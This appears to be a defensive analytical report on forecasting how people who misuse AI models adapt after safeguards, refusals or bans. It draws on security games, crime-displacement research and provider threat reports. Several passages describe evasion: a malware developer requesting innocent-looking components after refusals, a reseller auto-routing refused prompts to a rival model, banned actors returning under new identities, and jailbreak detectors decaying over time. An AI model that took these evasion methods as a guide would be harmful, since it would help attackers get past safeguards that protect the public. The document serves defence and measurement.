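The researchers combined the two middle answers in four ways. Suppose a participant thinks that May would need a 60% chance of winning to call an election but has only a 40% chance. If May always takes the better option, the probability of an election is zero. If the probability of each option is proportional to its value, the probability of an election is 40 / (40 + 60), or 40%. Quantal response with λ = 1 gives 45%. The ARA rule treats both answers as uncertain and moves the forecast closer to 50% when participants said they knew less about the subject.

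Participants' direct forecasts and separate judgements pointed in opposite directions in about 30% of cases, and nearly 64% of participants were inconsistent in this way at least once. Gomez and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasts that assumed the person always takes the better option scored worse than the direct forecasts. The other three rules scored better than the direct forecasts, and none of the three was clearly best.

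Much of this improvement may come from making cautious forecasts. With λ = 1 and values between 0 and 1, quantal response can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%, so it avoids the heavy penalties for being confidently wrong. Gomez and colleagues compared it with people's unadjusted direct forecasts. A stricter test would first move those forecasts towards 50% by a similar amount. Even after recombination, about half of the forecasts scored worse than a constant 50% would have. The rules also tended to improve the worst forecasters' scores while worsening those of the best, which is discouraging for a provider that employs good investigators.

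Thinking through the parts may have directly improved participants' forecasts. Most participants kept their original answer when asked again, but when people changed it, the Brier score improved by 0.05 on average. Averaging the recombined forecasts of only the participants who were consistent on all three questions gave a score of 0.194. We can't infer much from three events about how well the method would work on fraud or hacking.

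### Attackers in laboratory games

Researchers have tested models of attackers more thoroughly in security games, in which a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and a player chooses one to attack. Yang and colleagues used a game based on Los Angeles airport, with eight gates and three guards. Players saw the reward and penalty at each gate and the probability that a guard was there. In the games used to test the models' predictions, players chose a gate other than the one with the highest expected value 67% of the time.

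Guard schedules based on quantal response gave the defender a better average result than worst-case planning in all seven versions of the game, but worst-case planning generally did best against the single most damaging player. A provider might therefore use quantal response for fraud, where the total over thousands of attempts matters, and worst-case planning for weapons, where a single success could be a disaster. Two rival methods left one gate almost unguarded because its small reward and large penalty made it a poor choice for an attacker, but about 10% of players attacked it anyway.

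*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports on 11,102 games played by 547 people. Ordinary quantal response fitted the players' choices in only 8 of 100 versions of the game. Replacing expected value with a weighted sum of the guard probability, the reward and the penalty raised that number to 51. So the players tended to choose better options, but they judged "better" by a cruder rule than expected value.

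The researchers compared schedules based on the new model with schedules from a robust method, which doesn't model the player's choices in detail but limits how much the defender can lose when a player departs from the best choice. In 22 versions of the game, the new model did significantly better in 13 and significantly worse in one. When the researchers gave the robust method the same weighted sum and tuned it, the new model's lead narrowed to five versions against three. Most of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from knowing what players care about, and the robust method can use that knowledge too.

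The players were mostly online workers earning small sums, so the researchers repeated the test with 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. The experts chose more consistently, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for the online workers, but were still far from perfect. The new model beat a schedule designed for perfectly rational attackers in all 22 versions, 19 of them significantly. It led the original robust method by only six versions to three. In a larger game with 24 gates, it led by eight to three with the old weights and by 11 to one with new weights estimated from that game. A provider that borrows figures from another product should expect a similar loss of accuracy until it has its own data.

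These were single decisions, but real attackers can learn. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play poachers in a park with 25 areas and nine rangers, in five rounds over several weeks. After a success, 75% of players attacked a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. The researchers used worst-case patrols in the first round, fitted several models to the attacks, and used those models to plan new patrols. In the second round, all the existing models did significantly worse than worst-case planning. In one park layout, the defender's average result was −5.26 with a learned model and −0.18 with worst-case patrols.

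Kar and colleagues think the cause was the kind of data rather than the amount. The first round had shown players only a narrow range of patrol levels, so it gave little evidence of how they would react to others. Their new model allows for players' past successes and failures, and makes smaller adjustments for them in the early rounds, when players have seen few patrol levels. It outperformed the other models throughout, including in the second round. An AI provider with a log from one unchanging set of defences is in the same position as the rangers after round one, and has good reason to plan cautiously until it has seen attackers face several levels of protection.

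### Poachers in the field

Evidence from real poachers is less favourable to models of choice. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues compared 41 models using records from 2003 to 2015 from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. A set of five decision trees, which sort places by simple yes-or-no rules, did better than the previous best model, a complex one related to quantal response. In predictions for 2015, 63% of the places the trees marked had recorded attacks, compared with 13% for the older model. The trees found only 41% of the attacked places, while the older model found 63%, but rangers can't patrol everywhere and false alarms waste patrols.

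The researchers then sent rangers for a month to two areas that the trees had marked as risky. The rangers found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares that nobody had yet set. They recorded about ten times the usual number of findings. But the researchers had deliberately picked areas that rangers seldom visited, so some of the increase must come from looking harder.

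Later tests included areas with low predicted risk for comparison. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an eight-month trial in 27 areas with high or low predicted risk, and reports that later experiments in other parks confirmed that the model could identify hotspots. In a five-month trial at Murchison Falls, also in Uganda, the researchers didn't tell rangers which areas had high predicted risk. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that the rangers still put more effort into those areas, so a fair comparison has to count findings per kilometre patrolled.

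A model that predicts well where poachers go under the usual patrols may still be wrong about how they would respond to new ones. The planning system in *AI for Social Impact* uses a learned model to predict the probability that rangers will find a snare at a proposed level of patrolling. If rangers have rarely tried that level, the prediction is an extrapolation, whether it comes from a decision tree or a theory of choice.

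## How far past behaviour predicts attackers who can adapt

In the poaching game, about half of the players attacked a similar target again after a failure, and the rest tried something different. A provider that adds a safeguard needs to know what share of its attackers would do each. Terrorism analysts have debated a similar question, and researchers have measured how terrorists, ordinary criminals and hackers respond to new defences. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe people who adapted after an AI company refused their requests or banned them.

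### The dispute over fixed attack probabilities

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US national laboratories proposed that the new Department of Homeland Security assess terrorism with probabilistic risk analysis, a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. Analysts estimate the probability of each harmful event and multiply it by the consequences. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends this approach. It argues that the expected consequences of an attack are a useful first indicator of risk, and that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether the event is an attack, a natural hazard or an engineering failure.

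Brown and Cox object that an attacker can use the analysis itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, then chooses the middle one. As a result, the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. A less confident attacker might instead try whatever the experts think is most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

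Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at either. B seems the better choice for an attacker who only wants to succeed and knows only these odds. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker then turns to A. If the attacker can investigate both, we assume they choose A when both would work and don't attack when neither would. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from these figures.

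| Defence | Attacker learns nothing new | Attacker can investigate B | Attacker can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting B heavily is best only if the attacker learns nothing. Brown and Cox say that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should consider every possibility that fits the known facts and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that means protecting both targets lightly.

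By Brown and Cox's figures, when the attacker can investigate both options, the chance of an attack falls to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds. Without any protection, the expected deaths would be 720,000, compared with 600,000 if the attacker learned nothing. Brown and Cox say the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can investigate both options, because the attacker then sometimes stays away, but their figures don't support this if risk means expected deaths. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can often investigate with little effort, by sending a request and seeing whether the model refuses. A fall in the number of attempts may therefore mean only that attackers have stopped trying methods that fail.

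Past success rates can mislead too. Brown and Cox invented the following log, in which the defender sees only the bottom row.

| Attackers | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups. A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers nearly always use it. From the overall rates, the defender would conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed and would strengthen the defences against it. If everyone moved to B and each group kept its previous success rate with B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

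This is an extreme case. The elite attackers choose the less successful method 99% of the time, so B must have some drawback that the table omits, such as a high cost or few opportunities. That drawback would probably also limit how many of them switch to B. The example still gives a provider good reason to record attackers' skill along with their methods, because a method's low success rate may reflect the skill of the attackers who tried it more than how well it works.

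Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answer in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't consider what only the attacker knows, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim.

The two sides also disagreed about how well experts forecast. Brown and Cox cite research in which experts' probabilities for political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military system for predicting crises, which had a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox then quoted an evaluation of that system, in which simple models that relied heavily on the previous period's outcome came close to the target but missed every start and end of a conflict. A provider could make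 the same mistake by using a forecast that repeats last month's attack mix. If it adds one safeguard a year, the forecast might be accurate for eleven months and fail in the month after the safeguard, when the provider most needs it.

Ezell and colleagues and Brown and Cox disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. An analyst who knows that the attacker can investigate B can give A a probability of 40% and B a probability of 60%. These are ordinary probabilities of the kind Ezell and colleagues defend. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, and they are right that neither a past frequency nor an expert's guess does this automatically. But their examples prove only that adaptation can ruin a forecast, not how often it does, which depends on how real attackers behave.

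### Metal detectors and hijackings

According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, William Landes found in 1978 that there were far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. But counting hijackings can't show what would-be hijackers did instead.

Two kinds of terrorist attack are substitutes if attackers do more of one when the other becomes harder, and complements if the two rise and fall together. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) studied several kinds of international terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. It used vector autoregression, which predicts each quarter's count for every kind of attack from the recent counts of all kinds. It combined this with intervention analysis to estimate how the counts changed after each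 of six policies began.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, including kidnappings. The University of Alabama, where co-author Walter Enders worked, says other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one. If that is right, a forecast based on attacks before metal detectors would have predicted the total number of complex attacks quite well but the mix badly.

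Other research supports the fall in hijackings more firmly than the substitution. *Testing a rational choice model*, a statistical study of hijackings, found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. A summary of a systematic review published by Public Safety Canada also concludes that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but describes substitution only as something that may occur. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. Enders and Sandler had at most 84 quarters of data, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully exclude the effects of other changes that happened at about the same time as a policy.

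### When crime moves and when it doesn't

Hijackers are unusually committed, and ordinary criminals may give up more easily. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a specific crime harder to commit, such as better shop security. These evaluations included 574 checks for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls outside the area or category the measure protects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and diffusion was about as common.

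The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police, gives a breakdown of 572 checks.

| What might change | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

A change of method is the closest match to an attacker who tries another way to misuse a model. The 22% is the share of checks that found signs of such a change (11 of 49), not the share of criminals who switched. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement. A provider therefore can't use the figure as the share of its attackers who will change methods.

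The amount of displacement matters more to a provider than how often researchers find it. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the measures prevented more crime, on average, than they moved to nearby places. An older review of 33 studies found substantial displacement in only three. Researchers also examined 383 zones surrounding the areas covered by a British programme to improve poor neighbourhoods, and found signs that crime had moved into 2% of them and that the benefits had spread to 23%.

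These studies may miss some displacement, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges. Offenders can move to places that supply no data, or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. This problem is worse for an AI provider, because a user who moves to another company's model disappears from the provider's logs.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, what they are familiar with and what other opportunities they have. Career criminals and people who need money for drugs are more likely to look for another target than people who steal when they see an easy chance. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. Offenders who move tend to stay close by and choose targets and methods that suit their existing skills.

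Many people who misuse AI models probably resemble the casual shoplifter. However, switching to a rival model is much easier than travelling to a distant supermarket, and the rival requires almost the same skills as the original model. Displacement may therefore be more common among them than among the offenders in these studies.

Diffusion causes the opposite error. Criminals may not know how far a new measure extends, so some also avoid places it doesn't cover. If a provider starts banning fraudsters and other users wrongly think it has become better at detecting all misuse, hacking attempts may fall as well. A forecast of hacking based on the old log would then be too high.

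### Attackers who avoid work

The best evidence that attackers keep using the same methods comes from cyberattacks. Attackers often break into computers with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Contrary to what security experts have tended to assume, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that most attackers will not eventually exploit every flaw they can. They reason that a new exploit takes a lot of work, while an old one keeps producing income. They cite earlier research in which attacks used only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws.

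In one model, an exploit works on fewer and fewer machines as owners install patches. The attacker keeps using it until the extra income from a new exploit would justify the cost of developing one. The model predicts that attackers will reuse old exploits for a long time, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and rarely develop a second exploit for the same version of a program.

Allodi and colleagues tested this with the security company Symantec's records of more than a million computers, each covered for up to three years. In a dataset of 2.3 million observations, they compared pairs of earlier and later attacks on similar machines. About 20% of the pairs used the same exploit even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart. It took about 800 days for half of the machines to receive an attack on a new flaw. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), similarly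 found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it.

Attackers exploited two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which should be rare under the model. This apparent exception fits the theory well, because the code for one exploit was a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no work to make.

Slow change doesn't prove that attackers dislike work. Allodi and colleagues note that it could also happen because few people have the skill to write exploits, or because attackers have trouble finding suppliers. The researchers couldn't tell which attacks came from the same person. Symantec's products record only the attacks they recognise, so the data may leave out some new exploits and make reuse look more common than it was. The model covers only mass attackers, who go after large numbers of similar machines. It leaves out groups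 that choose a few valuable targets, who can study each victim and tailor the attack.

Symantec's records date from 2013 or earlier, and AI may since have made it less work for attackers to change methods. For example, a fraudster might earn €1,000 a month until a new safeguard cuts this to €700. A new method would restore the lost €300 a month but take €2,000 worth of work, so it would pay for itself in about seven months. If the fraudster expected the provider to block the new method within six months, they would keep using the old one. If an AI model cut the work to €200, the new method would pay for itself in less than a month, and the fraudster would switch.

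### What misusers of AI do after a refusal or a ban

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the attackers in its case studies usually added AI to their existing methods rather than inventing new crimes. Scam centres, for example, mainly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce social media content. If attacks are grouped by broad purpose, such as fraud or espionage, the mix may therefore change slowly.

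Accounts, wording and tools change faster. The October report says that scammers very often try to start again after a ban with some changes, probably to avoid detection. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News" returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. It had originally produced an unusual number of images, but after its return it concentrated on text and rarely asked for images. Its operators also had ChatGPT write instructions for making videos, apparently to use with another company's model. The group's earlier mix of text and image requests would have been a poor forecast of its requests a year later.

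Some people adapt to the model's refusals. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code. The developer mostly asked for components that also have innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. Others respond to public discussion. One scam network asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, after months of online debate about whether they are a sign of AI writing.

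Many attackers also have access to several models. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that they may use different models at different stages of their work. In the October report, OpenAI linked an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Neither company could have followed this actor from one service to the other using only its own logs.

One case shows how quickly displacement can happen. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026) reports that in May an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for dangerous virus research. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that served dozens of life scientists in a country where it doesn't offer Claude. The reseller's system automatically sent any prompt that Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model, so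 customers didn't have to choose to switch or even know that Claude had refused. Anthropic's log would show a blocked attempt, although the customer may have received the same help from the other model.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with other companies to shut down the relay. The operator returned within days under new identities. Within weeks the virus project was continuing, and Claude was helping to edit papers that described the work in less alarming terms. Anthropic says it can't be certain what the research was ultimately for.

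The most technically advanced example involves a different kind of defence, security products that detect malware. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operator who set up an AI-assisted process that rebuilt and redeployed hacking tools whenever these products detected them. The operator also used AI to check whether the products had flagged the malware, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The targets included Ukrainian and European government bodies.

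This operator was adapting to the security software that protects victims, not to Claude's safeguards, so we can't infer from the case how quickly the same person would get around a new classifier at Anthropic. But the case is relevant to the theory of the work-averse attacker. Mass attackers keep old exploits because replacing them takes a lot of work, and this operator had automated that work.

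Some attackers don't need to respond to a ban. The Next Web describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on AI models installed on the customer's own computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account, even though the misuse would no longer appear in the log.

Tests also suggest that determined attackers can adapt to defences in AI models. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that testers defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. These results show what skilled people can do when they try, but not how many of a provider's attackers will try.

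The published cases can't supply that number either. They rarely include people who give up after one refusal, which makes adaptation look more common than it is. But they also leave out the most successful adapters, because investigators recognise returning attackers by the habits that haven't changed, and someone who changes everything looks like a new attacker.

No provider appears to have published weekly or monthly figures showing how the mix of attacks changed after a new safeguard or model. The closest data are the half-year changes in the study of 832 banned accounts, which found a modest shift in techniques but didn't link it to any particular safeguard. Anthropic has since used the findings to update its classifiers for the highest-risk actors, so future attackers will face different defences than those in the study did.

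### When the assumption is good enough

A forecast that assumes attackers won't adapt works best over a short period in which the defences stay the same. After the defences change, its error grows with time. Suppose that each week, 5% of the attackers who haven't yet responded to a new safeguard find another method. The forecast will be wrong about 5% of them after one week, 19% after four weeks and about half after 13 weeks. Some attackers adapt faster. The reseller's system redirected prompts as soon as Claude refused them, so such a forecast can fail even in the first week.

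A provider's log can become a worse guide to future misuse even when the provider hasn't changed its safeguards. If a rival company tightens its safeguards, some of the users it bans may arrive with methods the provider has rarely seen. A new model can also make a previously useless kind of request worth trying.

Forecasts of total misuse are usually more reliable than forecasts of the mix of techniques. In the earlier example with two techniques, the weaker safeguard left the number of active attackers unchanged but quadrupled the number using technique 2. The metal detectors may have had a similar effect on terrorism. But a provider's total stays the same only if the attackers who switch stay on its service. If they move to a rival's model, the provider's total falls while the number of attempts across all companies doesn't change.

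Past behaviour is also a better guide to a large number of low-effort attackers than to a few skilled ones, partly because the two groups differ in motivation and skill, as in the research on crime and exploits, and partly because of their numbers. When thousands of people decide separately, one person's change of plan hardly affects the total. This no longer holds when one actor sends most of the requests, as in the invented month of fraud and copying.

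Even if few attackers adapt, they may cause most of the harm. Suppose a provider faces 1,000 low-effort attackers and 50 skilled ones, and each skilled attacker does 50 times as much harm as a low-effort one. After a new safeguard, 5% of the low-effort attackers and 80% of the skilled ones change their methods. These 90 attackers are about 9% of the total, but they caused about 59% of the harm before the safeguard.

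| | Attackers | Harm per attacker | Number who change | Harm from those who change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-effort | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Skilled | 50 | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,050 | | 90 | 2,050 |

Only about 9% of the attackers change methods, so the old log still describes most of them correctly. But those 9% cause 59% of the 3,500 units of harm. A manager who needs to know how many accounts to review could use the old log with little risk. Someone estimating harm should forecast the two groups separately and, for the skilled group, model how attackers choose their methods.

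The old log also remains a good guide if attackers don't suspect the new safeguard, as in the earlier example of a secret one. The forecast is least reliable when a visible safeguard blocks one method and another is easy to try. A banned user, for example, may simply open a new account or switch to a competitor's model. If the only alternative requires months of work or rare skills, more attackers will keep trying the old method or give up.

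Attackers who give up also violate the assumption. A provider that finds little displacement can't conclude that its attackers are non-strategic, because the safeguard may have deterred them. Estimates of future attempts based on the old log would then be too high. This error is less dangerous than missing a new method, but it could lead the provider to reject a worthwhile safeguard.

A provider can sometimes act without knowing whether attackers will adapt. It can make one forecast that assumes they won't and another that lets them choose their technique, then check whether the two lead to different decisions. In the example with two techniques, both forecasts were 250 successes when the safeguard cut technique 1's success rate to 0.3. When the safeguard cut the rate to 0.1, the forecast that assumed no response fell to 100, while the other stayed at 250. A provider that could tolerate 300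 successes could therefore install either safeguard without knowing how attackers would respond. If it could tolerate only 150, it would have to test for a response in its own traffic before relying on the stronger safeguard.

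## Detecting change and attacker response in a running system

A provider can test whether attackers have responded only if its estimate reflects current traffic. The updates described so far give an attempt from last year the same weight as one from yesterday, so after a long stable period the estimate barely changes when attackers change their behavior. Suppose a method makes up 10% of attempts for a year and then jumps to 40%. If the number of attempts per week stays the same, the estimated share five weeks later is only about 13%.

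### Giving old data less weight

The simplest remedy is discounting. Before adding each week's data, the analyst multiplies all the old counts by a number below one, such as 0.8. For each category in the Dirichlet-multinomial model,

new count = 0.8 × old count + this week's observed count

Last week's data then keep 80% of their weight, data from the week before keep 64%, and so on. The weights add up to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, so the estimate uses the equivalent of about five weeks of data. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), a paper on dividing resources fairly over time, calls this the effective window. It also defines a half-life, the time in which old data lose half their weight, which is about three weeks here.

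An estimate with a five-week memory can still be well off five weeks after a change. If the true share jumps from 10% to 40%, the estimate n weeks later is 40% − 30% × 0.8^n, or about 25% at three weeks, 30% at five and 37% at ten. The table compares three discount factors. Its last column gives the margin of error for a method whose share stays at 10%, assuming 100 attempts a week.

| Weight kept each week | Memory | Estimate after 3 weeks | Estimate after 5 weeks | Margin of error at a steady 10% |
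|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 weeks | 36% | 39% | ±4.2 points |
| 80% | 5 weeks | 25% | 30% | ±2.6 points |
| 95% | 20 weeks | 14% | 17% | ±1.3 points |

An estimate with a short memory responds quickly to real changes but also to chance variation. The analyst can choose the factor that would have given the best forecasts of past weeks.

The same method works for the attack rate. Multiplying both numbers in the earlier posterior, Gamma(140, 6), by 0.8 gives Gamma(112, 4.8). The mean stays at 23.3 attempts a week, but the standard deviation rises from 2.0 to 2.2 to reflect that the rate may have changed since the last count.

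### Detecting sudden changes

A constant discount factor discards useful data in quiet periods and still reacts slowly to a jump. *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data* (Chen, Irie and colleagues, 2016) varies the factor instead, in a model of how many visitors moved between 22 sections of the Fox News website in each half-minute. The system compares its usual forecast with one from a second model that gives little weight to older data. When the second model fits new data much better, the system temporarily gives old data much less weight. It also reacts to smaller discrepancies that build up over several intervals. One morning, a surge of visitors from the homepage to world news triggered three such adjustments within about two minutes.

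In an invented example, a provider has a posterior of Gamma(115, 5), with a mean of 23 attempts a week, and then records 45 in one week. This count is about 27 times as probable when the old data keep 10% of their weight as when they keep 80%. Following Chen and colleagues' rule, the provider sets the count aside as a possible outlier and cuts the weight of the old data to 10%. If the next week also brings 45 attempts, the estimate rises to about 39. If the provider instead used a constant factor of 0.8 and included both weeks, the estimate would be 31.

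Change-point detection treats the data as a series of stable periods separated by abrupt breaks. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates the probability of each possible time since the last break. It updates these probabilities with each new observation, based on how well each possibility predicted the observation and how often the analyst expects breaks. To forecast, it makes a prediction for each possible break time, using only the data since then, and averages the predictions.

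Suppose a provider sees ten attempts a week and estimates from long records that one method accounts for 10% of them. The method then starts appearing in four of the ten attempts every week. The analyst expects a break every 50 weeks on average and considers every value of the method's share equally likely after a break.

| Weeks since the jump | Probability that a break has occurred | Change-point estimate | Estimate with 80% discounting |
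|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| 2 | 75% | 33% | 21% |
| 3 | 98% | 40% | 25% |

Change-point detection is much faster here, but its results depend on how often the analyst expects a break. If the analyst expected one every 500 weeks, the probabilities would be 2%, 22% and 84%. Adams and MacKay assumed an average of 1,000 weeks between breaks when they analysed a century of deadly explosions in coal mines. A provider whose attackers respond to product launches would assume a much shorter interval.

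A single campaign can also look like a lasting change if one actor made all four attempts in the first week. If attackers switch gradually, no single break describes the change, so discounting older data may work better.

Neither approach shows whether attackers are using a new method or just known methods in different proportions. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for new methods. It measures how poorly each known method explains the last ten attack prompts and goes off only if even the best match fits badly three times in a row, so its decision depends on the last 12 prompts. It detected 45.8% of new methods, compared with 64.8% for a version that used the whole history. The advantage of using only recent prompts is that those sent before attackers switch methods soon stop affecting the result.

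Adding either version to an existing detector caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. However, the test can raise a false alarm when the last few prompts mix two known methods, because neither method explains all of them. A provider's overall traffic mixes many attackers, so the provider would probably have to run the test separately for each account or actor.

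### Ten months of jailbreaks

A provider also has to keep the detector up to date. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They used about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real chatbot users. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation based on JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten of the site's 76 suitable jailbreaks, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing support. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums.

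A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This would hardly affect a count of attempts. Out of 10,000 jailbreaks, the number detected would fall from 9,980 to 9,450, or about 5%. But the number missed would rise from 20 to 550, which matters far more to someone estimating how many attacks get through.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining with human labels. But the method gave almost no improvement over a fixed detector when the researchers started with only one week of human-labelled data and retrained only monthly.

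The self-trained detector also depended on gradual change. It caught only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data. A separate monitor, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. That monitor was less accurate on the main dataset, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it alongside the detector to alert analysts to new threats.

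Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design jailbreaks to evade it. Their results therefore show how detection gets worse as the popular types of jailbreak change, but not how attackers respond to the detector. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that tests with non-adaptive attacks often miss what a well-resourced attacker can do after learning about a defence. Such an attacker could also exploit self-training, because if the detector labels a new attack as harmless, the next round of training teaches it to keep doing so.

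### Four reasons an estimate can move

Before looking for a cause, the analyst should check that the change is larger than chance would explain. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compare averages over two seven-day periods. If the daily figure has a margin of error of 10%, the smallest change they can detect 80% of the time is about 7.6%. They treat this as a best case, because errors on neighbouring days can be related. In many of Pinterest's policy areas, changes in topics and difficult labelling decisions cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, so labelling more items doesn't always help.

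A real change in the figures can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New attackers | A fraud group arrives from a rival service | Separate new actors from those already in the log |
| New methods | Existing fraudsters change technique | Follow the same actors over time |
| Changed detector | Engineers lower its threshold | Run one frozen version over old and new logs |
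| Changed product | The provider adds image uploads | Compare users with and without the feature |

Suppose 100 actors use a technique in May and 160 use it in June. Between the two months, 10 actors stop using it, 20 switch to it from something else, and 50 appear in the log for the first time. New attackers therefore account for most of the increase, unless many of the 50 are banned actors who have returned under other names.

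To find out how much of a change in the number of flags comes from the detector, the analyst runs the same version on conversations from both periods. In another invented case, a provider gets 5,000 flags in April from version 1 of its detector and 8,000 in June from version 2. Running version 2 on the April conversations gives 7,400 flags, so the new version accounts for 2,400 of the extra 3,000 flags and changes in the traffic account for the other 600. Using version 1 for both months might give a different split, because version 2 may detect attempts that version 1 misses.

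The provider can do this only while it still has the April conversations, including those that nobody flagged. If it deletes them after 30 days, it can run both versions side by side for a few weeks before retiring the old one. Similarly, when Pinterest's engineers update the model that guides its sampling, they calculate results with both the old and new versions. They also keep the same version of the labelling model where possible, and periodically relabel old samples when policies or prompts change.

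Freezing a detector removes one source of change, but its error rates can still shift. Its sensitivity may fall when attackers change methods, as it did in the study by Piet and colleagues. Its false positive rate depends on what innocent users do, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold chosen on one set of harmless prompts may give a different rate on another. If a provider adds a tool for security professionals, for example, the frozen detector may raise more false alarms about hacking. People therefore need to review fresh samples from both periods.

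### Testing a safeguard on part of the service

Existing attackers who adopt a new method just after a safeguard appears may have done so for another reason, such as a widely shared post about that method. To help distinguish these causes, the provider can stagger the rollout, activating the safeguard first for a randomly chosen group of accounts and comparing them with accounts that don't yet have it. Outside events should affect both groups equally, so a difference that appears after activation is probably a response to the safeguard.

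The table shows an invented case. The figures are attempts per 10,000 accounts in the month before activation and the month after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique 1, with safeguard | 40 | 15 | −25 |
| Technique 1, without safeguard | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| Technique 2, with safeguard | 10 | 28 | +18 |
| Technique 2, without safeguard | 10 | 11 | +1 |

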